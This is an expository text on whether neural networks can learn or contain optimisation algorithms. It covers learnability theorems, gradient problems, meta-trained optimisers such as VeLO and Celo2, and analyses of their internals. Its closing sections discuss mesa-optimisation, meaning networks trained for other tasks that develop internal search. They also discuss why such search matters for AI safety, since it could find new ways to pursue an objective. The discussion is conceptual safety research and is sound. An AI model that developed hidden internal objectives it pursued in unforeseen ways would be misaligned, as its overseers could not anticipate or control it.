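They proved that Transformers can approximate Turing machines in this sense. The number of training examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and the logarithm of its running time T. For earlier constructions, the known bounds grow at least in proportion to T. Going from a million steps to a trillion multiplies those bounds by at least a million but only doubles the logarithm. The Transformers feed each output back in as the next input, for as many steps as the machine runs. They also keep all their earlier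 outputs, so their memory grows, unlike a recurrent network's state.

The proof relies on networks that keep working when their weights change slightly. For example, a network might multiply the number 1 by 100 weights in a row, each equal to 1, and answer yes if the result is above 0.5. If every weight drops to 0.97, the result is about 0.05 and the answer changes. But if the network rounds any value above 2/3 to 1 after each multiplication, every weight can be off by almost a third without affecting the answer. Wei and colleagues added such rounding throughout their Transformers. They also chose an error measure that favours weights with a wide margin of safety, which is a preference for one kind of simple solution.

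The theorem assumes that the weights minimising this measure can be found, although finding them exactly is computationally intractable. It therefore removes the statistical objection to learning Turing machines, but not the difficulty of finding the weights.

### Learning across many steps

Recurrent networks have a further problem, because the training signal may have to travel back through many steps. Take a single linear unit:

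h(t+1) = w h(t) + x(t)

Raising an input by 1 changes the state k steps later by w^k. Backpropagation multiplies by the same factor when it computes how an input contributed to an error k steps later.

| Weight w | Factor after 10 steps | Factor after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.0000000002 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.000027 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.105 | 2.70 |
| 1.1 | 2.594 | 13,781 |

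With a weight of 0.9, an input from 100 steps ago has about 1/38,000 of the effect of the latest one, so training adjusts the network almost entirely to recent inputs. This is the vanishing gradient problem. With a weight of 1.1, the earlier input has 13,781 times the effect of the latest one, and the gradient explodes. Raising that weight by 1% increases the factor to about 37,000, so a gradient step of ordinary size can completely change the network's behaviour. In larger networks, the matrix W replaces the weight w, and the slope of the activation function is also multiplied in at every step.

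A good optimiser has vanishing gradients by design, because its result should not depend on its starting point. With a weight of 0.8, the one-unit network's first guess has almost no effect after 100 steps. Training can still adjust the constant b, because b acts at every step and its total effect on the final state is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5. But a network that receives the objective only once must store it in a loop with a factor close to 1.

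Networks that run programs are even less suited to gradient descent. In the two-stack construction, each pop multiplies gradients by 4, so they explode over a long run of pops. The gradient through the unit that reads the top symbol is zero, because the clamp returns exactly 0 or 1 for every possible stack and small changes to the stored number almost never change its output. That gradient therefore gives no information about whether the program should have taken a different branch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied simpler problems with flat activation functions and solved them efficiently with an update rule that does not use the ordinary gradient.

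#### What gates repair

An LSTM stores a value c in a loop controlled by gates:

c(t+1) = f(t) c(t) + i(t) g(t)

Here g is new information, and the gates f and i take values between 0 and 1. Each step along this path multiplies the gradient by f. If f is 0.999, 90% of the gradient remains after 100 steps. The network can also set f close to 0 when the stored value is no longer useful, which a loop with a fixed weight of 1 cannot do.

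Gates repair only the storage path. The gate values depend on earlier outputs, and gradients that pass through the gates to those outputs can still vanish or explode. Many training programs therefore scale down any gradient above a chosen size. Gates also don't help a network learn parity over a hidden subset, because the gradient there contains too little information.

In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024) proved that gradient descent from random starting weights can train recurrent networks that have no gates. In their networks, each unit feeds back only to itself, and the activation function is smooth and bounded. For a certain class of targets, a large enough network trained for long enough reaches any chosen average error. Halving the error takes about four times as many units and steps if the algorithm keeps the weights close to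 their starting values, and eight times as many if it doesn't.

The result depends on a threshold for the recurrent weights, which is 1 for an activation function with a maximum slope of 1. The required size and number of steps grow moderately with sequence length below the threshold, but the bounds grow exponentially above it, as the table suggests.

This setting is closer to ordinary training than those of most positive theorems, but it covers a narrow range of networks. The weights barely move from their random starting values, and units cannot pass information to one another from step to step. The networks that run stacks or knapsack algorithms do not fit these conditions. The theorem also bounds only the error on the training examples, so it does not by itself guarantee good predictions on new ones.

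### Learning algorithms in the starting weights

Abbe and Sandon also proved a positive result. For any algorithm that learns a family of functions from examples in polynomial time, some polynomial-size network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time reaches nearly the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. If the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns the hidden subset that full gradient descent fails to learn. The method still works when the gradients contain some noise.

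The starting weights contain a circuit for the chosen learning algorithm, and the gradient steps feed it examples and update its memory. These weights do not depend on which function the network has to learn, but someone has to supply the algorithm. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which contain no such algorithm. Abbe and Sandon see "no obvious reason" to replace a working algorithm with this network in practice. Their result does mean that no one can prove general limits on this kind of training without restricting the starting weights, the noise or some other part of the method.

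Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, asked whether one can always redesign a network so that it trains well. Suppose a program can compute good weights for a network from the training data. Welper builds a larger network around the original one, and gradient descent on the larger network produces exactly the same weights, taking one more step than the program does.

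The first gradient step copies the correct labels into some of the weights, where the simulated program can read them. The construction represents each state of the program's controller as a corner of a many-sided solid, and shapes the loss so that each gradient step moves from the current corner to the one for the program's next state. When the program halts, the last gradient step flips a switch that makes the original network start using the weights the program computed. No gradient passes through the original network during training.

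If the loss must never rise during training, the extra layers may need to be too wide to build. For a program with two tapes of 100 cells each, the bound on the width is about 10⁶⁴ for each state of the controller. Allowing the loss to rise lowers the bound to four units per state and 400 for the tapes, plus some for the labels. This smaller version still needs a special form of gradient descent, a fixed step size and a precise rule for when to stop. Welper says the construction "is not intended for practical computations". It runs a known training program through gradient steps, so it is weak evidence of what gradient descent would find by itself.

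### Finding the algorithm by chance

Abbe and Sandon's network needs someone to write its learning algorithm into the starting weights. In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) designed a network that can find its own learning algorithm. They proved that, given enough extra examples, it learns about as well as any polynomial-time learning algorithm that a Turing machine of constant size can run. These algorithms include Gaussian elimination, so the network can learn the parity of a hidden subset of input bits in polynomial time.

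The network works on a grid of numbers that holds the training examples and the machine's tape. A small five-layer network updates each cell using the 3-by-3 patch around it. The same weights apply to every patch and at every repetition, which makes the design both convolutional and recurrent. Local updates suit a Turing machine because each step changes only the cells near the head. The number of weights in the small network depends on the size of the machine, while the grid and the number of repetitions can grow with the data.

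Training draws the small network's weights at random, and gradient descent does not change them. Gradient descent passes through the examples once and stores each in its own row of a memory layer. To classify a new input, the full network runs the learning algorithm on all the stored examples. The training procedure repeats the random draw many times and keeps the network that does best on a separate set of examples.

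For a machine with s states, the chance that one draw does at least as well as the chosen algorithm is at least s^(−cs²), where c is a constant. This bound does not depend on the length of the strings or the number of examples, so the total time is polynomial. But if c were 1, the guarantee for a ten-state machine would be only one success in 10¹⁰⁰ draws. Goel and colleagues say that their constants are much too large for practical use.

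The design has some familiar parts, including shared weights and random initialisation, but its search is closer to Levin's universal search than to ordinary training, since it tries programs until one works. Here, gradient descent only records the data. Goel and colleagues also suggest choosing the random weights by their average performance on several learning problems. This could produce an algorithm that works on new problems, which is the aim of meta-training.

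### Supervising the intermediate steps

Training becomes much easier if the examples show how to reach the answer. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* for a simple recurrent network with ReLU units and random starting weights. The task is again to compute the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, this time half of them.

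Suppose the string has eight bits and the final answer depends on only four of them, the relevant bits. Each training example includes the final answer, the parity of the first two relevant bits and the parity of the last two. The final answer is the parity of those two results. With more relevant bits, the labels form a larger tree, in which each result combines two earlier ones. The network receives the string followed by the intermediate results and learns to predict each result from what came before.

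The theorem's estimate of the units, examples and gradient steps needed grows exponentially with the number of earlier items on which each label depends. With the tree of intermediate results, each label depends on only two earlier items, however long the string is. Wies and colleagues therefore proved that polynomially many of each are enough when the intermediate results are available. Without them, the final label depends on half of the string, and full gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than chance.

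During training, the network always receives the correct intermediate results, but in use it relies on its own predictions, so one mistake can make all the later results wrong. The chance of a wrong final answer is still at most the sum of the error rates for the separate steps, each measured when the earlier results are correct. With 128 relevant bits there are 127 results to predict, so if each step has an error rate of 0.01%, the final answer is wrong at most 1.27% of the time.

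The same proof covers every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A circuit of logic gates can compute any such function for inputs of a given length, and the training examples can include the output of every gate. In principle, a simple recurrent network can therefore learn any polynomial-time optimiser for problems of a fixed size, if the training examples show the whole calculation bit by bit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from the final answers alone.

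The network and training method are fairly ordinary, although the theorem requires a very wide network and trains only the recurrent weights. Training is helped mainly by the intermediate steps that the teacher supplies. The teacher must already know the hidden subset to write down the intermediate parities, and must already have an optimiser to write down its steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber gave the same kind of help to the LSTMs that imitated backpropagation.

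Experiments show a similar advantage in other networks. Wies and colleagues trained a Transformer the size of the language model BERT-base to compute the parity of a hidden subset of bits. On 32-bit strings, it learned nothing in more than two million training steps when given only final answers, but learned easily when also given intermediate results. They also cite an experiment by Nye and others in which a language model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers rose from about 35% to over 99% when its training data included the working.

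Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested training with less detailed supervision. Each example was a group of small images, each showing a sloping line, and the task was to say whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. One network was trained only on the final answer, while a second was also given the direction of each line, but not the steps for combining them. The second network learned much faster. For larger groups, the first made no visible progress even with eight times as many training steps.

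It is unclear how many intermediate steps of the calculation must be labelled for training to succeed. The proof for parity uses more intermediate labels as the string gets longer, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number would give a similar advantage. Optimisation may need less help of this kind, because computing the objective after each step shows whether the candidate has improved, and this doesn't require knowing how a good optimiser works.

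## How well do recurrent networks trained to optimise perform?

Meta-training rewards a network for optimising or learning well, so nobody has to write the algorithm by hand. In 2001, Younger and colleagues tried meta-training recurrent networks with ordinary gradient descent. They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one, and that adjusting the weights should improve the learning algorithm they encode.

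The training data had to include many tasks, since a network trained on a single function could store it in its weights. In the simplest experiment, each task was one of the 16 possible functions of two true-or-false inputs, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The network received 256 random examples of one function, then 256 of another, and so on. At each step, it got two new inputs and the correct answer for the previous step, so it had to work out the current function from past answers.

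Of the recurrent designs the group tested, only the LSTM succeeded on every set of tasks. After meta-training, an LSTM with six memory cells and six ordinary units learned a new true-or-false function in about 10 steps. This is close to the minimum, because it takes about eight random examples on average for all four combinations of inputs to appear. A larger LSTM learned quadratic functions of two variables from about 35 examples each. This was further from the ideal, since six exact examples are usually enough to determine the function's six coefficients.

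The group found that the memory cells of the true-or-false learner held a four-digit binary code for the 16 functions. The network was identifying which function it had been given, and its code would be useless for any other set of tasks. The quadratic learner stored continuous values instead. It also produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen, which the group believed gave early errors more influence. Many hand-designed optimisers similarly reduce their step size over time.

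### An LSTM that trains other networks

The optimiser that Andrychowicz and colleagues built in 2016 can handle far more variables because it uses a separate copy of the same small LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, for each variable. An ordinary program supplies the gradients and stores the candidate.

To meta-train the LSTM, the program draws a random problem and uses the LSTM to change the candidate 20 times. It adds up the objective's values over these 20 steps and backpropagates through them to find how each of the LSTM's weights affected the total. Adam, a hand-designed optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable, then adjusts those weights. The run continues in segments of 20 steps until step 100, when the program draws a new problem. The total includes the value at every step because the earlier segments would provide no feedback if only the final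 value counted. To save computation, the method ignores how the LSTM's weights affect the gradients the LSTM receives later.

The first test used functions of the form ‖Aθ − y‖² with ten variables, the family from the lookup-table example. On new functions, the LSTM reached much lower values in 100 steps than gradient descent, Nesterov's method, or two methods with adaptive step sizes, Adam and RMSprop. The group had tuned the step size of each of the other methods. However, all of these methods use only gradients, and Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, would solve each problem in one step.

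Another LSTM learned to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It also beat the four hand-designed methods when it ran for 200 steps instead of 100, when the small network had 40 hidden units instead of 20, and when the small network had two hidden layers instead of one. But it failed when the group replaced the small network's S-shaped activation function with ReLU. The LSTM still received correct gradients, but as the small network trained, they changed in ways that had not occurred during the LSTM's own training.

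The method transferred better on the task of redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. After meta-training on one style, the LSTM still did very well with a new style and images of twice the resolution, which have four times as many variables.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later learned optimisers have trained networks with more than a billion weights, and some have run for tens of thousands of steps.

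### Why meta-training is difficult

Training on short segments favours update rules that make quick gains. As a simple example, the table shows how far above the minimum of the earlier function, with curvatures of 1 and 4, gradient descent ends up when it starts from (0, 0).

| Step size | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.0012 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | 1,670 |

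A step size of about 0.26 gives the smallest error after one step. It brings x₂ almost to its target immediately, but x₁ then approaches its own target slowly. After ten steps, a step size of 0.4 leaves an error about 13 times smaller than 0.26 does.

In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same bias when they meta-trained only Adam's step size. They started from 0.001, close to the best value for training a small digit classifier for 10,000 steps. Meta-training with short segments lowered the step size and made the results worse, while segments of 1,000 steps or more raised it and improved the results.

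Longer segments reduce this bias but can make the gradient explode. In the example, raising the step size from 0.6 to 0.601 changes x₂ by about 49 after 20 steps, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.401 changes x₂ by less than 0.00001.

Long runs cause problems even when the optimiser converges. Metz and colleagues give the example of minimising (w − 4)(w − 3)w² with a momentum method that starts at w = −1.2. With little momentum, it settles in the valley at w = 0, where the function's value is 0. With more, it reaches the deeper valley near w = 3.6, where the value is about −3.1. With more still, it swings between the valleys before settling in one. In long runs, a tiny change in momentum can therefore change which valley it ends in, and the gradient on either side of that change does not reflect the jump.

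To smooth out such jumps, they minimised the average loss over small random changes to the optimiser's weights. An evolution strategy can estimate the gradient of this average without backpropagating through the run. The group combined this estimate with one from backpropagation and gave more weight to the less noisy one. The variances of the two estimates could differ by a factor of 10²⁰. The resulting optimiser trained small image classifiers of the kind used in its meta-training faster than tuned hand-designed methods, even in actual running time.

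A later method, persistent evolution strategies, updates the optimiser after short segments but keeps a running total of the random changes made since the run began. This lets it include the delayed effects of earlier changes, which ordinary truncation leaves out.

Backpropagating through an optimiser has another problem, which Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) studied in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*. As the number of steps grows, the computed derivative of the solution can move away from the correct value before approaching it. Leaving the early steps out of the derivative calculation reduces the problem and saves memory. Unlike judging an optimiser on short segments, this method still runs the optimiser to the end.

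### Scaling up: VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, avoided truncation by running every training task to the end and scoring only the final loss. They used an evolution strategy on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips for about four weeks. The tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers.

VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 units for each block of weights in the network being trained, such as one layer's weight matrix. The LSTM receives the current loss, the fraction of the run completed and summary statistics, and outputs the weights of a tiny network with two layers of four units. This tiny network then computes the change to each weight in the block. The design saves computation because the LSTM runs once per block instead of once per weight.

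Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks that each took less than an hour on one chip. Without any tuning, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned step size on all of them and was more than four times as fast on about half. It also beat a variant of Adam on more than 85% of the tasks, although the group had tried 1,000 settings of that variant per task. The 83 tasks resembled the ones used to meta-train VeLO, although the group had chosen them separately.

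VeLO did worse on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and fell behind an untuned hand-designed optimiser. It also did worse as runs approached or passed 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. In one chemistry task, VeLO got better results in 46,000 steps than the usual optimiser did in 184,000, but its results got worse when the run lasted 200,000 steps or more.

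VeLO was meta-trained only on runs that started from random weights, and when it took over a partly trained network from another optimiser, the loss immediately jumped. On a simulated walking task, VeLO learned a gait with one training method but earned much less reward than Adam. With another method, the simulated creature only learned to stand still.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO against five hand-designed optimisers, all with default settings, on four larger tasks from a standard benchmark. Within the time limit, Adam reached the target performance on the training data in all four tasks, and VeLO in only one. On data held back from training, VeLO reached the target in three tasks and Adam in one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO may have done better here because it minimised less thoroughly, which prevented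 overfitting. If so, its advantage on new data is weak evidence that it is a better optimiser.

They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user has to specify how many steps the run will take. When they gave VeLO 75% of the true number, it reached a training target it had otherwise missed on an advertising task, but it missed the target on a chemistry task where it had otherwise succeeded.

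### Cheaper optimisers that transfer further

Later groups tried to improve transfer without the enormous amount of computation used to train VeLO. *μLO* (2024) changed how learned updates scale with the width of a network. Its optimisers outperformed VeLO on wider versions of their training tasks and transferred better to networks five times as deep. *Celo* was meant to be as versatile as VeLO but took only 24 hours to meta-train on a graphics processor. According to *Celo2*, it failed on large tasks because it had also learned its own step-size schedule.

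*Celo2* leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. Its meta-training used four tiny image-classification tasks and runs of at most 2,000 steps. It then trained an image model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long. It reached VeLO's final loss on new images in about half as many steps as VeLO, and it beat tuned AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. On three Atari games, it performed about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

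Huang, Thérien and colleagues introduced a training method called ELO in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026). They point out that if every meta-training run starts from random weights, an optimiser gets far more practice at the beginning of training than at the end. ELO saves the point in each run where the loss was lowest and starts 80% of new runs from a saved point. With that share set to 90%, meta-training reached step 91,221, even though no single segment lasted more than 2,000 steps.

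Meta-training using saved points alone was unstable because an untrained optimiser could not handle these late stages. ELO therefore begins by imitating a hand-designed optimiser, then gradually shifts the reward towards lowering the loss. Copying each update gives the network the kind of step-by-step supervision that made parity learnable. The shift in reward then allows the learned optimiser to outperform the hand-designed one, which pure imitation would not.

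Huang and colleagues used ELO to retrain Celo2 and a simpler learned optimiser on the same four tiny tasks. Meta-training each optimiser took less than seven hours on one graphics processor. The table compares the resulting ImageNet accuracy of two kinds of image model after 50,000 steps.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simpler learned optimiser | 65.3% | 32.1% |
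| Simpler learned optimiser with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The gains for the simpler optimiser are large, while Celo2's lead over AdamW is modest. For each optimiser, the group tuned the step size and how strongly to distort the training images. The learned optimisers needed stronger distortion to avoid overfitting.

Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They attribute this partly to the very small training tasks and suggest combining ELO with methods like μLO's.

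Even a good learned optimiser may be inconvenient to use. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026) note in *PyLO* that running a small network for every weight involves moving a lot of data in and out of memory. Existing software also worked only in the programming framework JAX, so they released a version for PyTorch, which more researchers use.

### What trained optimisers do inside

An optimiser's results alone do not show which algorithm it runs. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent optimisers that received only the gradient as input, and examined their states. The four tasks were linear regression, minimising a two-variable function with a curved valley, and training two small neural networks.

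Each learned optimiser had a lower average loss over its run than momentum, RMSprop and Adam, even though the group had chosen the best of 2,500 settings for each of these three on every task. On linear regression, momentum kept improving late in the run, but the learned optimiser had a lower average loss because it made faster progress at the start. Meta-training minimised the average loss, which favoured fast early progress.

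Maheswaranathan and colleagues held an optimiser's state fixed and varied the gradient to see how the update changed. For ordinary gradient descent, the graph of the update against the gradient is a straight line whose slope gives the step size. For the learned optimisers, the graph flattened at very large gradients. This has much the same effect as gradient clipping, which many training programs use to limit large gradients.

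The group also searched for states that stayed the same when the gradient was zero. Near such a state, the network's complicated update is almost linear and breaks up into separate directions, each of which follows a simple rule:

v(t+1) = βv(t) + αg(t) + constant

Here v is the state's position along one direction, and g is the gradient. This is the momentum rule, where β is the fraction of the old v that remains. In the optimiser for the curved valley, a single direction produced most of the momentum effect. In some optimisers, β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and these optimisers performed as well as momentum.

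This comes close to meeting the earlier standard for carrying out an algorithm's steps, because a simple translation connects the network's state to the quantities momentum uses. But the linear rule holds only near the resting state, and the outside program still stores the candidate.

Two of the optimisers, those for linear regression and digit classification, also had a built-in step-size schedule. Even without gradients, their state drifted from its starting point towards the resting state, and the step size changed along the way. All four optimisers reduced the step size after a series of large gradients, as RMSprop does by a different mechanism.

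The digit optimiser used different step sizes for different layers. The group suggests that it detected the layers from the size of their gradients, but the evidence is only correlational. The group also does not fully explain how the mechanisms work together. The mechanisms were broadly similar across tasks, but their details were tuned to each task, which may help explain why learned optimisers often transfer poorly.

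Metz and colleagues found that VeLO also developed a schedule, although nobody had programmed one. Its steps grew quickly at the start of a run and shrank towards the end. Step sizes for different blocks of weights differed by up to a factor of a million. The loss also dropped sharply just before the expected end of the run, which is consistent with VeLO's poor performance when training unexpectedly continued past that point.

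### How much of the generality is learned

Learned optimisers became more reliable on unfamiliar tasks partly because engineers designed more of the algorithm by hand. VeLO's LSTM learned when to change the step size, what to store in its state and how to treat each block of weights. *Celo2* instead uses a small network with two layers of eight units and no learned memory. It takes running averages of past gradients as input, and people chose how quickly each average fades. These averages form a kind of recurrent state, but training sets only the rule that turns them into an update.

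Celo2 also rescales every update to a standard size. For weight matrices, it borrows a calculation from Muon that makes the update act about equally strongly in every direction. In the version for language models, AdamW handles some of the remaining weights. On a 30-million-parameter language model, a basic version of the optimiser reached a loss of 3.81 with update rescaling and 3.96 without it. The loss was 4.42 without randomly rescaling the networks in meta-training, which exposes the optimiser to a wider range of gradients.

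A comparison with Muon isolates the learned part better. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in applying the borrowed calculation to the small network's output instead of to ordinary momentum. In training a language model with 124 million parameters, this version had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, but it finished at 3.3559 and Muon at 3.3564. The learned rule therefore added almost nothing to the final result in that test.

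The more recent optimisers are still far more general than the ones from 2001 and 2016. From only four tiny image tasks, they learned rules that also work on language models and games. On the scale of generality described earlier, they solve a broad class of problems, but that class consists of neural network training tasks with useful gradients. It excludes problems such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. We also don't know which tasks they are sure to work on, because the evidence comes from test tasks rather than convergence proofs.

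There is much less evidence that training produces a complete learner inside a recurrent state. Without gradients from an outside program, Younger and colleagues' LSTMs had to determine what to remember and how to update and use it, but they learned only functions of two variables. VSML later did much the same for small image-classification tasks, although a program gave it the output error.

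## Do networks trained for other tasks contain optimisers?

The learned optimisers in the previous section came from training that rewarded optimisation. A mesa-optimiser would have to arise because searching for high-scoring options helps with some other task. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this could happen, partly citing evidence from recurrent networks. Engineers had already built agents that plan by running gradient descent internally, and Andrychowicz and colleagues had shown that a recurrent network can learn an optimisation algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that training might produce an entire planning agent of this kind, including its internal optimisation steps, if the network design was expressive enough.

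The universality theorems help with that last condition, but they do not make the outcome likely. They cover every program, so the proof that some weights run a tree search also shows that other weights check parentheses or look up answers in a table. The LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues is better evidence because it was produced by training, but that training rewarded optimisation directly. These results support the claim that a network trained for another task could contain an optimiser. Estimating how likely that is requires knowing what the task rewards and which weights the training method can find.

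### What would lead training to an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues expect internal search to pay off when a network faces many different situations. In their simple model, training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. Training divides the rest among N situations that each require different behaviour, so each situation gets:

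(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, which gives each situation 50.5 bits, barely more than the 50 it would get without internal search. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which gives each situation 10 bits, double the 5 it would get without internal search.

The model assumes that search ability takes about the same number of bits however many situations there are. That is plausible for a general-purpose search procedure, but nobody knows the shape of f for a real network. If even weak search needed more than 100 bits in this example, training would never produce it.

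A preference for simple solutions could also favour optimisers. A list of every turn through a large maze is long, while a program that can solve any maze is short, so training that favours short descriptions might find the general solver even if it used only one maze. A preference for fast solutions has the opposite effect, because it favours rules worked out in advance over search at the time of use. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. This is doubtful, because a circuit can imitate T steps of search with roughly T log T gates, whereas a table for 100-bit inputs has 2^100 entries. The smallest circuit might well be one that searches.

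To reach an optimiser, gradient descent also needs a path along which performance improves almost all the way, because it changes the weights a little at a time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. Half of a tree search may be useless, but half of a gradient step on a regression problem already moves the prediction in the right direction, so simple gradient steps are a likely place to start looking for optimisers in trained networks.

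### Does recurrence make optimisers more likely?

An optimiser repeats the same step many times. A recurrent network uses one set of weights for every step, so training has to find the step only once. In an ordinary layered network each layer has its own weights, so training has to find ten separate copies of the step to produce a ten-step optimiser. A Transformer applies each layer's weights to every position in its input, but in parallel, and no result passes through the same layer again before the output. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a stored state to make mesa-optimisers more likely, because saving intermediate results gives a network more time to compute.

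A recurrent state only summarises the inputs so far. A Transformer has access to the inputs themselves, so a large enough one can recompute whatever a recurrent network would have stored. This can fail when the network makes random choices. Suppose a model has to pick a random number, publish a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and reveal the original later. A recurrent network can keep the number in its state, but a model given only the published history cannot recover it unless its input also includes the random bits.

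This reply is right about what the two designs can represent, but "large enough" obscures how many layers a Transformer may need. A 20-layer Transformer performs only 20 layers of sequential computation for each output. If an algorithm needs 1,000 steps in order, the Transformer must use a shortcut or write down intermediate results and read them back. Recurrence therefore has an advantage for long iterative algorithms. For short ones, the experiments below show that training can also produce the repeated step in separate layers.

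### Adapting without searching

A network can get better at a task without changing its weights or searching for anything. For example, a recurrent agent might train on many pairs of slot machines in which one machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 20%. Given a new pair, it will try both machines and then mostly play the better one. Some AI safety researchers have taken behaviour like this as a sign that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, often creates a second learning algorithm inside the network. Others find it unremarkable, because an agent has to use past payouts to play slot machines well, just as it has to look at the ball to play Pong.

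A network can produce this kind of improvement with a very simple rule, staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss. In the example, this rule plays the better machine eight times out of nine in the long run and wins 82% of the time, compared with 55% for random choice. It uses only the last machine and the last result, and never compares the two machines. A different network might count the wins on each machine, estimate both payout rates and choose the higher one, which is a small search with an explicit score. Both networks adapt, but only the one that compares estimates meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. An observer would have to look inside the networks or test them carefully to tell them apart.

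There is no sharp line between a good model of a task and a learning algorithm. If rain always lasts two days, a forecaster needs to remember only the last two days. But if the pattern changes from month to month, a good forecaster has to work out the current pattern from recent weather. As the number of possible patterns grows, a general method for fitting them eventually becomes simpler than a list of them all. Similarly, a language model that starts adding numbers correctly after a few examples may have recognised a task it had learned in training, rather than learned the task from the examples.

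The distinction matters for safety because a system that searches can find a new way to reach its objective in an unfamiliar situation, while a thermostat cannot. But the absence of search is only mildly reassuring, because a network that runs a powerful learning algorithm in its state could also produce new behaviour without listing and comparing options.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

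Most of the evidence about optimisers inside trained networks comes from simple regression. A network reads pairs of numbers x and y, where y = wx for some unknown w, and then has to predict y for a new input q. If the first guess for w is 0, the gradient of the total squared error ½Σ(wx − y)² is −Σxy. One gradient step with step size η therefore sets w to ηΣxy, and the prediction becomes:

η × (sum of xy over all the examples) × q

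A linear attention layer can compute this prediction exactly. It derives a key and a value from each earlier position and a query from the current one, then outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. If the keys are the x's, the values are the y's times η, and the query is q, the output is the prediction above. With the examples (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (0.5, 1), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, both calculations give 5.4, while the correct answer is 6.

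This is an optimiser only in a loose sense, because the layer multiplies and adds without measuring the error or comparing different values of w. The term fits better when several layers work on the same problem in turn.

In the sequence-prediction experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, each sequence followed its own randomly chosen rule, so memorising one rule didn't help. They trained a single layer of linear attention, giving it each observation together with the previous one. The trained layer's error matched that of one gradient step, and its weights had almost exactly the pattern of the researchers' construction, so the mechanism is visible in the weights themselves.

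With six layers, the weights were again so regular that the group could replace the 3,200 numbers in each attention head with 16, with almost no loss in performance. Besides taking gradient steps, the trained network's layers rescaled the input so that a gradient step would work better. In the example above, the squares of the x's add up to 2.25. Dividing the new input by 2.25 before taking a step of size 1 gives 4.5 × 3/2.25 = 6, the exact answer. With many variables, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix, which successive layers can approximate with increasing accuracy.

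The evidence for full Transformers, with standard attention and non-linear layers, is less direct. Simple readouts recovered the next item and the rescaled input more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. As the input grew longer, the errors of networks with three and seven layers also fell almost exactly as they would for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. This match is more convincing because the group had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to resemble the networks. Still, other algorithms might produce the same decodable quantities and matching answers.

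A mistake the networks made is more revealing, because the proposed mechanism explains it. After training, von Oswald and colleagues gave the networks ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Although the networks had never trained on regression, their predictions improved with more examples after getting worse at first. The mechanism treats every item as an input and the next item as its answer, so it correctly pairs x₁ with y₁ but also pairs y₁ with x₂. With n examples, there are n − 1 of these false pairs. A least-squares fit to the same pairs also got worse at first.

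All of this concerns rules that are linear, or become linear after a suitable transformation of the data, and artificial sequences of numbers.

### When training yields something else

Even the simplest of these models may learn something other than gradient descent. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed how a single layer of linear attention changes during training. In their sequences, each coordinate is multiplied at every step by its own unknown complex number of size 1, so it rotates without changing magnitude. They proved that, from suitable starting weights, training converges to one step of gradient descent if the first item of each sequence meets a certain condition, which holds, for example, when its coordinates are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

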